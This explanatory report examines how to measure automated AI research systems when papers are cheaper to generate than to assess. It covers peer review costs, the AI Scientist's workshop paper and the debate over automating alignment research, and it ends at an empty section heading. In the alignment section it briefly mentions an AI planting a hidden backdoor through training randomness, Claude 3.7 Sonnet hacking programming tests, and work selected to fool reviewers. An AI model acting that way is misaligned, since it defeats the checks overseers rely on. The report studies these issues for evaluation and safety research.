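# Evaluating AI research capability when generation is cheaper than assessment

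## How research is assessed and what cheap papers change

An automated research system is an AI system that carries a project from an idea through experiments to a finished paper, with little or no human work. The best-known ones work in machine learning, where the experiments run entirely on computers. In 2026 such a system can write a complete paper for between a few dollars and about a thousand. Finding out whether the paper adds anything reliable to knowledge still takes an expert hours. Anyone who wants to measure how good these systems are at research therefore has to deal with papers that are easier to produce than to assess. Peer review is the natural place to begin, because scientists already use it to judge one another's work.

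### How a conference reviews a paper

Computer scientists publish much of their best work at yearly conferences. Three major AI conferences are the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) and the conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). ICLR posts its reviews publicly, even those of rejected papers, which makes it the easiest of the three to study.

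Under the ICLR author guidelines for 2027, a submission is an anonymous manuscript with at most nine pages of main text. Review is double blind, so authors and reviewers do not see each other's names. Reviewers bid on papers they would like to read, and each paper goes to three or four of them. Under the ICLR reviewer guide for 2026, each reviewer should read the whole paper, look up related work and then answer four questions: what problem the paper tackles, whether the approach is well motivated and well placed in the literature, whether the evidence supports the claims, and whether the result matters. The reviewer writes up the answers with scores and a recommendation. The authors then reply and may revise the paper, and reviewers may change their scores in response. An area chair, a researcher who looks after a batch of papers, weighs the reviews and discussion, sometimes calls a meeting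 over a borderline case, and settles the decision with more senior chairs.

Reviewers at ICLR 2026 gave each paper an overall rating of 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10, with 6 as the acceptance threshold, and scores from 1 to 4 for soundness, presentation and contribution. *Learning What Evaluators Value* (2026) analyzed 75,859 reviews from that year and found that overall ratings cluster around the threshold. In its simple model of acceptance, if one randomly chosen reviewer changed their rating by one level, the decision would flip for about 30 percent of papers.

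Reviewers mostly judge the text. Authors may upload their code, but under the ICLR guidelines reviewers are "encouraged, but not required" to look at it, and they don't have to read the appendix either. A typical conference review is therefore close to a manuscript-only review, in which the reviewer, human or AI, sees the paper but not the material behind it.

The ICLR program chairs, explaining their policies for 2027, distinguish between the correctness and the significance of a paper, both of which a reviewer has to judge. Correctness is mostly objective but can take a huge amount of work to verify, while significance depends on a research community's taste in problems. A paper contributes to knowledge only if it passes on both counts, which means its findings have to be valid, new, important and honestly reported. A review score is a reviewer's estimate of all this after a few hours with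 the text.

Conferences also host workshops, which are smaller meetings on a single theme. They typically publish no proceedings, and their bar for acceptance is lower. One ICLR 2025 workshop accepted 70 percent of submissions, while the main conference accepted 32 percent. Workshop acceptance is therefore weaker evidence of a paper's quality. This matters because the first AI-written paper to pass peer review did so at that ICLR workshop.

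### What an automated research system does

The system that wrote it is The AI Scientist, built by the Tokyo company Sakana AI with academic partners and described by Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2026) in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*. A language model proposes research directions within a subfield, each with a hypothesis, a reason to care about it and a plan for experiments. The system searches a database of published papers and drops ideas that are too close to existing work. Next it writes code and runs the experiments. One version starts from a template that humans supply. The other writes its own code from scratch and tries many variants in a branching search, where the best result at each stage becomes the starting point for the next. The system keeps notes throughout, in the style of a lab journal. Then it fills in a blank conference template section by section from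 its notes and plots, and searches for literature to cite in up to 20 rounds.

Other systems divide the work slightly differently. *FARS* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) adds a planning stage that turns the idea into an ordered list of experiments before any of them run. All of these systems produce a candidate paper, which is a finished manuscript whose merit nobody has yet established.

As one more step, The AI Scientist has an automated reviewer read the paper. An automated reviewer is an AI system that returns scores, comments or an accept/reject decision. This one writes five separate reviews following NeurIPS guidelines, then the model acts as area chair and decides whether to accept the paper. Automated review is fast enough to use on a whole conference. In a pilot for its 2026 meeting, AAAI gave each of 22,977 papers one AI review alongside at least two human ones. Verma (2026) reports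 in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* that the system finished in under 24 hours. However, this speed is not evidence that the judgments are sound, and describing how they go wrong requires a few terms.

### Artifacts, error rates and targets

A paper's artifacts are the code, logs, raw outputs and data behind it. An artifact audit checks the paper's claims against them. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the simplest case, which is checking whether a number in the paper matches the number in the results file. A reader who never opens the file can't detect a mismatch, however carefully they read the paper.

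An assessor's false positive rate is the share of papers deserving rejection that it accepts. Yamada and colleagues estimated this rate at 17 percent for human reviewers and 52 percent for their automated reviewer on papers from 2025, treating conference decisions as correct. The automated reviewer was more lenient overall, and it also rejected fewer of the papers that deserved acceptance (17 percent, against 52 percent for humans). Because conference decisions are themselves noisy, these rates measure agreement with a committee more than whether reviewers judged the papers correctly.

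The base rate is the share of good papers in a batch before assessment. Suppose an assessor accepts every good paper and 17 percent of the bad ones. If 50 of 100 papers are good, the assessor will accept those 50 and 8 or 9 bad ones. If only 10 are good, the assessor will accept those 10 and about 15 bad ones, so most of the accepted papers will be bad even though the assessor is just as accurate. An accepted paper is therefore less likely to be good if it comes from a batch with few good papers, and such batches are easy to produce when generating papers takes little time or money.

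Goodhart's law holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people make it a target. A university that promotes staff by their number of publications will get more publications, many of them with less substance. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?*, apply this idea to automated research. Authors who can easily get papers accepted have a reason to keep submitting them, and the extra submissions give tired reviewers a reason to rely on surface signs of quality, which makes acceptance easier still. The argument uses a game-theoretic model with illustrative numbers, so it describes how a decline could sustain itself but doesn't establish whether one is under way.

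### What a paper costs and what a review costs

The cost of generating a candidate paper varies by a factor of more than a hundred. In 2026, Zhang and colleagues gave off-the-shelf coding agents a short set of guidelines and got 117 papers for roughly $1,000, or about $9 each. The same year, Tang and colleagues ran their purpose-built system for 417 hours and got 166 papers for about $186,000, or about $1,120 each, including the rent on a cluster of graphics processors. *AI for Auto-Research*, a survey by Kong, Sun and colleagues (2026), cites an earlier figure of about $15 per paper for The AI Scientist. These figures cover running costs but not the salaries of the people who built the systems or the time of the people who later judged the papers.

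The only evidence of how long a careful review takes is reviewers' own estimates. In a 2021 survey by ISMIR, a conference on music information retrieval, reviewers estimated an average of 3 hours per review. Journal reviewers report more. *A billion-dollar donation*, a study of the time researchers spend on peer review, cites three surveys, one with a median of 5 hours and two with averages of 6 and 8.5 hours. It uses 6 hours as its estimate, partly because people tend to overestimate how long they work.

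At the lower figure of 3 hours per review, a conference paper with four reviewers takes 12 hours of expert reading. If we assume $60 an hour, only to give a sense of scale, the reading costs $720. That is about 80 times the cost of a $9 paper but less than the cost of a $1,120 one. Assessment therefore costs more than generation for the cheap systems, but for the expensive ones it depends on how thorough the assessment is.

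A conference review is a fairly shallow check by the standards of science as a whole. *AI-Native Academia Should Build a Community Verification Layer* (Zong and Zhang, 2026) sets out eight levels of checking. The lowest is a note on whether a paper is relevant to a topic. Higher levels include checks of a single claim, technical audits, runs of the authors' code and reproductions of the analysis. The highest are replication with new evidence and successful use by others. A reviewer who spends three hours on a manuscript will usually reach the middle of that range at best.

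Whoever runs the system pays the $9, but other people review the papers. These reviewers are mostly unpaid, and Verma notes that many are graduate students and other early-career researchers. A person who submits a hundred cheap papers does almost none of the work of finding out that they are worthless.

### Submissions and reviewers

Reviewers have little time to spare. In its retrospective on that year's process, ICLR (2026) reported 19,525 valid submissions and 76,139 reviews, or about 3.9 reviews per paper. It accepted 5,355 papers, which is 27.4 percent of the valid submissions but about 39 percent of those that stayed in until a decision, because authors withdrew more than 5,000. According to the ICLR fact sheet, submissions rose 68 percent from 11,603 the year before, while the number of reviewers rose 18 percent, from 18,325 to 21,674.

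ICLR 2027 was larger again. Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker (2026), in *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To*, count 40,458 papers with public ratings and 125,048 reviews by early November. Reviews per paper had dropped to about 3.1, and the conference had switched to a coarser four-level rating scale, which makes raw scores from the two years hard to compare. Assuming 3 hours per review, they estimate that the first round of reviews alone took 188 working years.

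Submissions to other venues have grown similarly. AAAI received nearly 29,000 submissions for 2026, about double the year before. *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei, 2026) reports that NeurIPS submissions rose from 9,122 in 2021 to 21,575 in 2025 and 30,709 in 2026. It estimates 184,000 hours of reviewing for the 2026 round, but this time allows only 2 hours per review, so the totals for the two conferences aren't directly comparable.

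Journals are also receiving more submissions. *The Verification Bottleneck* (Achim, 2026) cites publishers' figures showing that submissions to Elsevier grew by about 20 percent between 2024 and 2025, to more than 4.2 million, while Springer Nature reported growth of more than 30 percent, to 3.1 million. For most of the twentieth century, the number of scientific publications grew by 4 to 6 percent a year. Data from one major submission system show that researchers accepted 43 percent of review invitations in 2018 and 22 percent in 2024. Invitations on that system more than doubled over roughly the same period, so the number of acceptances probably held steady or rose a little, but editors now have to ask about twice as many people to find each reviewer.

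How much of the growth comes from AI is unclear. The ICLR chairs say that much of it predates tools good enough to play a real part in research, but that people can now produce "paper-shaped objects" in fields they do not know, with claims they cannot check themselves. Achim cites an estimate that researchers produced 24 to 89 percent more manuscripts after they started using language models, depending on the field and the researcher. The ratings data that Arbuzov and colleagues analyze cannot separate AI from other causes of the jump at ICLR 2027.

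Conferences can recruit more reviewers, as AAAI did when it tripled its program committee to 28,000 for 2026. But the ICLR chairs warn that new reviewers may not spot common mistakes in experimental design or know whether a finding is new. About a fifth of ICLR 2026 submissions had no author on the reviewing committee, which is one reason the conference now limits how many papers people may submit. An automated research system can produce any number of submissions without adding any qualified reviewers.

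### The measurement question

The number of papers a system writes is no guide to its research ability, and checking each one properly may cost more than generating it, so researchers differ on how to measure that ability. Some would submit the papers to blind peer review alongside human work, which Yamada and colleagues call perhaps the fairest test. Others, including Zhang and colleagues, do not trust a review score until someone has compared the paper with its code and logs. A third approach replaces papers with tasks whose answers can be checked by a program or against a known result. Still others would measure whether research moves faster once people use the system, rather than judge its individual outputs.

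## Why checking a contribution can cost more than producing it

Checking an answer is often easier than finding one. A hard sudoku can take an hour to solve, but anyone can check a filled grid in a minute or two by looking for repeated digits in each row, column and box. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, gives a more extreme example. If someone multiplies two 1,000-digit prime numbers and shares only the product, finding the primes is practically impossible, but a computer can check a proposed pair in a split second. If research papers were like this, it would hardly matter that AI systems produce many bad ones, because readers could quickly discard them.

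### What makes an answer easy to check

Computer scientists group problems of this sort in a class called NP. A yes/no problem belongs to NP if every "yes" has a short certificate, which is evidence that a fixed procedure can check in a number of steps that grows no faster than some power of the problem's size. For the question "does this sudoku have a solution?", the certificate is the filled grid. Checking it requires no skill at sudoku or knowledge of how the solver found the answer, and two careful checkers will always agree.

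Most computer scientists believe that some problems in NP are much harder to solve than to check. But NP is defined to include only problems whose solutions are easy to check, so it doesn't show how common easy checking is elsewhere. John Wentworth, a researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems act as people intend), makes this point in the discussion of his essay *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024). His example is shopping for a fridge. He can't write down a test for which fridge best serves his long-term values, so no proof could show him which one to choose.

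A filled sudoku grid is an easily checked proof that the puzzle has a solution, but nobody knows of a type of proof that is always short for showing that a very large puzzle has none. Several of the claims behind a research paper are also claims that something does not exist.

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), Wei compares how hard tasks are to check with how hard they are to do. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as computing it. Other tasks take longer to check than to do. Someone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in one sentence, but finding out whether it is good for people would take years. Wei adds that preparation can make checking easier. With an answer key, a grader can mark a competition problem instantly, and with enough test cases, a programmer can check code without reading it. But someone has to prepare the key first,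 and no key exists for a new research question.

A contribution has to be valid, new, important and honestly reported, and each requires a different kind of check. A computer-checked proof certifies only validity. An assessor can reject a paper at the first serious fault, but accepting one responsibly means checking all four. Papers with no obvious faults therefore take the most work to assess, and many fluent AI-written papers look that way at first.

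### Validity

Checking validity means finding out whether the evidence supports the claims. According to Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation and Verification*, a reviewer has to identify the main claims, find the evidence for each, work out the unstated assumptions, and decide whether the methods suit the question and the evidence bears on the claims. Ma thinks this is often the most laborious part of a review and puts much of the blame on the format. Authors have a network of claims and evidence in mind but flatten it into prose that reads well, so every reader who wants to check the paper has to rebuild the network. If an AI system wrote the paper, there may never have been such a network.

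Ma proposes that authors publish the network alongside the paper. That would help with tangled arguments, but some claims can't be checked by reading. Suppose a paper reports that its method A beats an existing method B by 1 point on a standard test, based on one run of each. Results in machine learning vary from run to run because training usually involves random choices. If each method's standard deviation (roughly, how far single runs typically fall from its average) is 1.5 points, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 1.5 × √2, or about 2.1 points, about twice the claimed gap. If A and B were equally good, A would still come out at least 1 point ahead in about 32 percent of such comparisons.

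A checker who wants to settle the question needs many more runs. By convention, the test should find a difference at most 5 percent of the time when there is none, and it should detect a true 1-point gap 80 percent of the time. With n runs per method, the difference between the two averages has a standard deviation of 1.5 × √(2/n). To meet both requirements, the true gap has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 times that figure, where 1.96 comes from the 5 percent and 0.84 from the 80 percent. Solving for n gives:

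n = 2 × 2.8² × 1.5² ≈ 35.3

That means 36 runs per method, or 72 in total, to check what the authors produced with 2.

The number of runs needed depends heavily on the size of the gap. A 3-point gap would take only 4 runs per method, while a half-point gap would take about 142. A checker can use fewer runs by giving both methods the same random choices, if that makes their results rise and fall together. But 72 runs only deal with random variation, so they don't show whether the authors tuned A carefully and left B on its default settings, or whether test data leaked into training.

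A reader who sees one run per method, and knows roughly how much runs vary, can tell in a minute that the evidence doesn't support the claim. But finding out whether the claim is true takes 72 runs, and the authors would have needed the same 72 to find out for themselves. Checking the claim takes more runs than the 2 used to produce the paper because the authors skipped a step that a careful researcher would have counted as part of the research.

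A conference could require authors to make all 72 runs and publish the results. Reviewers could then check the claim with a short calculation, using the table of results much like a certificate. The table would be useful only to the extent that reviewers trusted that the runs took place as described.

### Honest reporting

To gain that confidence, an assessor has to compare the paper with its artifacts. Matching numbers to a results file is quick, but other comparisons take expert attention. Generated code can run without errors and still implement the wrong algorithm, as Kong and colleagues note, so someone has to read it against the description of the method. Ma also points to invented citations and to results that did not come from the stated procedure.

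Omissions are harder to find than mismatches. Suppose again that A and B are equally good, and that the authors try five variants of A, each against a fresh run of B. The chance that at least one variant comes out a point or more ahead is about 85 percent. If the authors report only that variant, every number in the paper will match the files, but the result will mislead readers. A checker could find the problem from a log of the other four comparisons. A missing log wouldn't prove there were no other runs, because the authors may have deleted it. Only a record that the authors could not edit would settle the question. Without one, the checker can repeat the experiment, which again requires the 72 runs.

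### Novelty

Novelty is also easier to disprove than to establish. One earlier paper with the same method disproves it, but a checker who wanted to establish it would have to know that no such paper exists, including any that describes the method in different words.

Experts can miss such papers when they aren't looking for them. In a 2024 study by Si and colleagues, experts rated a shuffled mix of research proposals by people and by a language model, and judged the AI-written ones more novel. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) instead told 13 researchers in natural language processing to assume that AI-written documents contained copied ideas and to look for the sources. Of the 50 documents, 36 were new proposals that Gupta and Pruthi generated with Si and colleagues' code on topics the experts knew well. The other 14 were examples that earlier teams had chosen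 to publish: four of Si and colleagues' proposals and ten papers by an early version of The AI Scientist.

The experts scored each document from 1 (completely original) to 5 (a method that matches one or two earlier papers step by step). A score of 4 meant that a significant part of the method came from two or three earlier papers without credit. Gupta and Pruthi then emailed the earlier papers' authors and adjusted the scores based on their replies. Twelve documents, or 24 percent, had a confirmed score of 4 or 5. The share rises to 36 percent if it includes cases where the original authors could not be reached. Five of the 14 published examples were among the confirmed cases.

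One of them was a proposal called "Semantic Resonance Uncertainty Quantification", about estimating how sure a language model is of its answers. Its steps matched those of a 2023 paper one by one, but under new names. For example, the earlier paper's weighted adjacency matrix became a "resonance graph". The reviewers in Si and colleagues' study, who were asked how novel the idea seemed, did not notice the match and thought it was novel.

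The 24 percent figure may be too high, because people who are told to look for copying may see too much of it, and in four cases the original authors lowered a score by two points or more. It may also be too low, because the experts had limited time and may have missed other sources. A larger problem is that the study included no human-written proposals for comparison. Researchers also reuse one another's methods without credit, so the figure doesn't show that AI systems do it more. The proposals came from a 2024 model, and the rate may differ for current systems.

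Gupta and Pruthi also tested automatic detection. They had a language model disguise the ideas of 480 published papers as new proposals and asked two models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, to spot the copying under different conditions:

| What the detector had to work with | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| The proposal and the paper it copied | 88.8% | 89.0% |
| The proposal and a search engine for papers | 51.3% | 68.5% |
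| The proposal alone | 1.3% | 32.7% |

When given the source, the models recognized the copying nearly nine times in ten, so most of the difficulty was in finding it. Two other tools, the academic search system OpenScholar and the commercial plagiarism checker Turnitin, detected none of the 36 copied proposals in their tests. Every proposal in these tests was a copy, so the results don't show how often a detector would wrongly flag an original one. Better search tools should raise detection rates, but failing to find a match will still be weaker evidence of originality than finding one is of copying.

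Ma argues that reviewers can often form a first opinion on novelty from an abstract and their knowledge of the field, which is one reason to treat validity as the check that takes more work. But the resonance proposal shows that a first opinion can be very wrong. A thorough novelty check may well take as much work as a validity check, and reviewers rarely have time to check novelty that thoroughly.

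### Importance

The importance of a result depends largely on what other people later do with it, so most of the evidence does not exist when reviewers read the paper and may not appear for a long time. One reader of Wentworth's 2024 essay lists inventions, such as zeppelins, supersonic airliners and hydrogenated vegetable oil, that looked like good ideas until people had built and sold them. In some cases the problems took decades to emerge.

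Assessors ask experts how promising an idea looks instead of waiting to see how it turns out. To test how well such ratings hold up, Si and colleagues followed up their 2024 study by having researchers carry out both AI-written and human-written ideas and reviewers rate the results. The AI ideas had scored well as proposals, but their scores fell more than those of the human ideas. Kong and colleagues also report in their survey that generated ideas often get worse once somebody implements them.

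The way the system chose its ideas may explain part of the drop. As Gupta and Pruthi describe it, Si and colleagues' system produced about 4,000 ideas per topic, removed near-duplicates, and had a language model compare the remaining proposals in pairs over five rounds to pick the strongest. This kind of comparison favors proposals that read well, and the model can only estimate from the text whether they would work.

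Carrying out an idea tests it much better than reading about it does, but takes far more resources. It still doesn't fully measure the idea's importance, because a method can work exactly as its authors hoped and never be useful to anyone else.

### The dispute over automating alignment research

AI alignment researchers have argued at length about whether checking work is easier than producing it. Some hope to hand much of alignment research to AI systems, because the problem may be too large for people to solve in time. This plan depends on whether people can recognize good alignment research when an AI system produces it.

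In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, defended the plan partly by arguing that evaluation is easier than generation. Christiano (2022) makes the claim more strongly in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, writing that in his experience of research and development, verification is "much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain". He was answering Eliezer Yudkowsky, who doubted that people could verify an AI system's contributions to alignment. Christiano gives little argument for the claim, so most of the support for it comes from Leike's examples.

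Several of those examples come from daily life. Spectators can tell who is winning a match they could never play in, and buyers can compare phones they could never build. For research, Leike cites a NeurIPS experiment in which two committees reviewed the same papers. Writing a NeurIPS paper takes more than 1,000 hours by his estimate, while four reviews take about 12 hours in total. Yet the two committees agreed on 77 percent of accept-or-reject decisions.

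This is weaker evidence than it looks. If two committees each accepted a quarter of the papers at random, they would still agree 62.5 percent of the time, mostly on rejections. Two committees can also agree and both be wrong, since neither reruns the experiments. Leike compares a person who writes a paper with a person who reviews it, but an automated research system removes most of the 1,000 hours spent producing the paper without reducing the 12 hours spent reviewing it.

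Leike's claim does hold in the sense most important to his plan, which is that a researcher can usually judge work faster than they could have done it, so it can make sense to spend their time judging. Leike also argues that if alignment research were no easier to evaluate than to produce, a person who solved the problem could never convince anyone else. That is a good argument that experts can eventually check such work, but it doesn't show that they can do so quickly or for many papers.

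Leike himself names cases where the principle fails or may fail. Buyers can't test nutritional supplements without a laboratory, and the market is full of poor ones. Code is harder to judge if it is too dangerous to run. An author who wants to deceive can hide a flaw where evaluators don't know to look. For example, a malicious AI system could plant a backdoor in a model just by controlling the randomness in that model's training, and an evaluator who didn't know this trick would find nothing wrong with the code.

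Wentworth thinks this kind of ignorance is normal. *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (Wentworth, 2023) compares the human evaluator to a client in a comedy sketch who asks an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular, some of them in green ink. Clients who don't understand what they are asking for can't judge what they get, and they can't improve it by trial and error because they don't notice that anything has gone wrong. In the 2024 essay, Wentworth applies the argument to the things in his house. He expects that if he researched almost any of them in depth, he would find an unnoticed flaw that makes his life worse, such as a desk and screen that slowly give him a sore neck.

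Readers of that essay objected that Wentworth had changed the question. They argued that even if a chair has hidden faults, sitting in it to see if it is comfortable is still easier than building one. Wentworth replied that a single property people can't verify is enough to cause trouble if their safety depends on it. Both sides have a point, because Christiano and Leike compare the effort of checking work with the effort of doing it, while Wentworth asks whether the check will catch the faults that matter. Wentworth's question matters more for measuring research ability, since a quick check that misses those faults gives the wrong score.

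The plagiarism study supports Wentworth on one point. Reviewers who rated novelty missed a copied method, while experts told to look for copying found it. But the study also suggests that a little guidance can make up for a lot of missing knowledge, which defenders of the plan are counting on. Evaluators can often confirm a flaw they might not have found alone once a person or an AI system points it out. In an early OpenAI experiment that Leike cites, people given a model's critiques found 50 percent more flaws than people working unassisted. Each confirmed flaw is reliable evidence against a piece of work, but when the critic finds no more flaws, some may remain.

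Checking also gets harder when the producer learns from the checks. A commenter on Leike's *A minimal viable product for alignment* (2022) objected that selecting research that looks promising to a human reviewer also selects research that fools the reviewer. This can happen even when the test is fixed and objective. Leike, who remains optimistic about alignment overall, gives an example in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) when listing worrying signs in early models with heavy reinforcement learning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet often hacked test cases, passing programming tests without solving the task.

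The philosopher Joe Carlsmith takes a position between the two camps. His *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) divides research by how people can check it. The easiest kind to check is "number go up" research, where progress means a better score on a clear measure. Next is normal science, such as biology or most experimental work on AI, where people have to judge whether an experiment was worth doing and what its results mean, but can test their interpretations with further experiments. The hardest kind is conceptual research, such as philosophy or forecasts of the distant future, where people can only think about a claim and argue over it.

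Carlsmith argues that people have a good record of evaluating normal science because experiments and mathematics eventually settle many disagreements. Disagreements in conceptual research last much longer, which he takes as a sign that people evaluate it poorly. Alignment research includes both kinds. He is fairly optimistic about automating the experimental part, which could then help people find better ways to evaluate the conceptual part. He admits that this second step will be difficult, because experiments on evaluation methods need cases where the right answer is known.

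The division explains much of the disagreement, since Christiano's experience comes from fields with experiments and Wentworth worries most about problems that nobody yet understands. It explains less about how much work checking takes. The comparison of methods A and B is a "number go up" problem, so we know how to check it, but doing so still took 36 times as many runs as the authors made.

Carlsmith also separates judging a piece of work from judging the process that produced it. Scientists do both with their colleagues. A reviewer who can't check everything in a paper usually has reason to believe that the authors were trying to get it right. Ma notes that a plausible paper used to take expertise and months of work, so its existence was some evidence that the authors were serious. Reviewers have much less evidence of this kind about an AI system. They could gather some by testing the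 system on problems where they can check the answers, but they would then have to assume that it behaves the same way on problems where they can't.

Researchers at Anthropic avoided part of this problem in a 2026 project on automating alignment research by choosing tasks with existing benchmarks, such as reducing deception or resisting jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards). They left aside tasks such as supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, where people's own mistakes could keep them from catching an AI researcher's errors. Even on the tasks they chose, when a fix improved the score, someone still had to check whether it worked in new situations and whether it had made the model less capable.

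## The case for blind peer review as the test

Jeff Clune, a University of British Columbia computer scientist who helped build The AI Scientist, thinks AI-written research should face the same blind peer review as human research, as do his colleagues at Sakana AI. Yamada and colleagues call this an "AI scientist Turing test", after Alan Turing's proposal to judge a machine by whether people can tell its conversation from a person's.

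One argument for blind peer review is consistency. Universities treat accepted papers as evidence that a doctoral student can do research, and it is hard to explain why an acceptance should stop being evidence when a machine wrote the paper. Reviewers make mistakes, but they make them about human papers too. Blind review also provides a human baseline, because the same reviewers score human papers in the same round. Most other tests require recruiting people to set one.

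Peer review can also assess open-ended work, including papers on questions nobody had asked before. This matters because choosing the question is a large part of research, and a task with a checkable answer has to start from a question somebody else chose. Reviewers can even give credit for a failed experiment if the failure is informative.

Blind review is meant to stop reviewers from marking a paper down on principle because a machine wrote it, or from being generous because it is a curiosity. Intology, a company with a rival system called Zochi, argues in *Zochi Publishes a Paper* that contributions "should be judged by their substance rather than their source". The developer also doesn't choose the reviewers. By contrast, *ScientistTwo* (2026) describes a system whose papers outscore the average accepted paper at ICLR 2026 and NeurIPS 2025, but automated reviewers gave the scores.

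Supporters of the test don't want developers to flood conferences with papers. Sakana AI's *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025) recommends submitting a small sample, with the organizers' permission, and warns against systems whose only purpose is to pass review.

### The workshop experiment

The AI Scientist was tested at the ICLR 2025 workshop I Can't Believe It's Not Better. The workshop collects short papers on deep learning's limitations in practice and welcomes negative results. The ICLR leadership, the workshop organizers and a university ethics board approved the experiment.

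The team gave the system the workshop's broad theme and used the version that writes its own code. The system first got a basic version working, tuned the settings, ran the main experiments, and finally changed or removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered. A model that can read images checked the plots for faults such as unclear labels.

The team and the organizers settled on three AI-written submissions to avoid overloading the reviewers. These went into a pool of 43 papers. Reviewers knew that a few papers were AI-written but not which ones, and they could opt out of reviewing any that might be. The team had decided beforehand to withdraw all three whatever the outcome, because researchers have not yet agreed how to treat such papers.

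One paper received scores of 6, 7 and 6, which put it in the top 45 percent of submissions. The other two scored below the usual threshold for acceptance. The organizers said they would very likely have accepted the first paper if the team had not withdrawn it. Because they knew about the withdrawal, they skipped the meta-review, where they would have weighed the reviews and made a decision. "Passed peer review" therefore means that the paper's average reviewer score was above the usual threshold. Sakana AI acknowledges that the organizers could in theory still have rejected the paper.

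The successful paper is about LSTMs, an older type of neural network that reads a sequence one step at a time. The system's idea was to penalize the network during training when its representations of neighboring steps differed sharply. This was meant to help the network combine familiar pieces into new expressions. In tests on made-up arithmetic problems, the penalty did not improve results and sometimes made them worse.

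The team also reviewed the three papers itself, as if they were submissions to the main ICLR conference. It concluded that one was good enough for a workshop but none for the main conference. In Scientific American's *An AI-authored paper just passed peer review. The scientific community isn’t ready*, Clune said the papers "are okay but not great". He found some of the ideas creative but thought the system struggled to carry them out.

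Jodi Schneider, an information scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, told the magazine that a mediocre graduate student could also get one paper in three into a venue that accepts 70 percent of submissions. If each of three papers had a 70 percent chance, about two would be accepted on average, and at least one would be accepted 97 percent of the time. One acceptance in three is therefore no sign that the system does better than the typical author there, and only weak evidence that it does worse. Even if the three papers had been a random sample of its work, a 95 percent confidence interval for its acceptance rate would be about 1 to 91 percent.

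One pass still shows that a machine can meet this bar at least once. Before the experiment, a skeptic could reasonably have doubted that a system working from a broad theme could write a paper that specialists would score in the middle of a pool of human papers.

### What the reviewers missed

The reviewers sensibly asked for a clearer explanation of why the penalty should work and for tests on other kinds of network and other tasks. When Yamada and colleagues examined the paper together with its code, they found more serious problems.

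About 57 percent of the test examples also appeared in the training data, because the system had drawn both sets at random from the same generator without checking for duplicates. This matters a lot in a paper about generalization, because a network can answer a repeated example from memory. The test was therefore a weaker measure of performance on new expressions than it should have been. The overlap could also have hidden a real benefit of the penalty, which makes the negative result less informative.

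The text also had faults. The paper credited the LSTM to a 2016 work by Goodfellow and colleagues, although Hochreiter and Schmidhuber introduced it in 1997. It also didn't make clear that the code applied the penalty to the embeddings, the network's representations of its inputs. A reader could easily think the penalty applied to the hidden states, which carry the network's memory from one step to the next.

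The reviewer who gave the 7 summarized the method as a penalty on the hidden state and praised the idea of "squeezing the hidden representations", so the highest of the three scores was partly for a method that the system had not tested. This reviewer was fairly confident. One of the reviewers who gave a 6 chose a confidence level that means they quite likely did not understand central parts of the paper.

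Passing peer review therefore doesn't establish that the paper's claims are true. Yamada and colleagues themselves recommend against taking the system's findings at face value and suggest that researchers treat its papers as hints of ideas worth following up.

Supporters of blind review can fairly answer that human workshop papers are read just as lightly, and that some of them must contain leaked test data too. Equal treatment makes sense if the aim is to compare machines with people. But reviewers usually trust human authors to know their own method, and with only 3 AI-written papers among 43, a reviewer would reasonably assume that a paper had a human author. Blind review protected the system from prejudice, but it also kept reviewers from learning a fact that would have justified checking the work more closely.

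### How the team chose the three papers

The three submissions came out of a much larger set of attempts. The supplement to the paper by Yamada and colleagues gives the numbers:

| Submitted paper | Ideas generated | Experiment attempts | Write-ups | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty for LSTMs | 25, shared with the next paper | 8 | 24 | Scores of 6, 7 and 6 |
| Label noise and model calibration | The same 25 | 6 | 7 | Below the bar |
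| Pest detection | 136 | 16 | 6 | Below the bar |

The three submissions, one of which passed, came from 161 ideas, 30 experiment attempts and 37 write-ups. People made the selection at every stage. They looked for ideas that fitted the workshop and seemed within the system's reach. They dropped experiments if the code failed or did not properly test the hypothesis. In the finished drafts, they looked for intact citations, properly placed figures and the right length.

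Yamada and colleagues reply that the filtering saved money but did not change the papers, since without it the system would have written the same three papers along with many others. This is a good answer to anyone who doubts that a machine wrote the successful paper, because people selected the draft but did not write or edit it.

The reply doesn't help us judge how good the system's papers usually are. The reviewers saw 3 of 37 write-ups, after machine learning researchers had checked that the code ran and matched the idea. That check removes some of the faults that a reader of the manuscript can't see, and three write-ups picked at random would probably have done worse. Calling the result a success rate of 1 in 37 would also be wrong, because many of the write-ups were alternative versions of the same projects and no workshop reviewer saw the other 34.

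Some of the human help also went beyond selection. Sakana AI reports that the team encouraged the system to repeat the chosen experiments several times to make the results more reliable. Repeating experiments can change a paper's contents as well as its cost. For the pest detection paper, people chose real-world datasets in advance and changed the prompt to steer the system toward fields such as agriculture. They then chose an idea that suited the pest dataset. A system working alone would have had to make these decisions itself, although making them doesn't amount to writing the papers.

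The filtering also makes the cost of a pass hard to state. Clune estimates that a passable paper takes about $140 and 15 hours, according to Scientific American. A full account would add the discarded attempts and the hours experts spent sorting through ideas, code and drafts. Those hours could easily cost more than the computing.

### Zochi at a main conference

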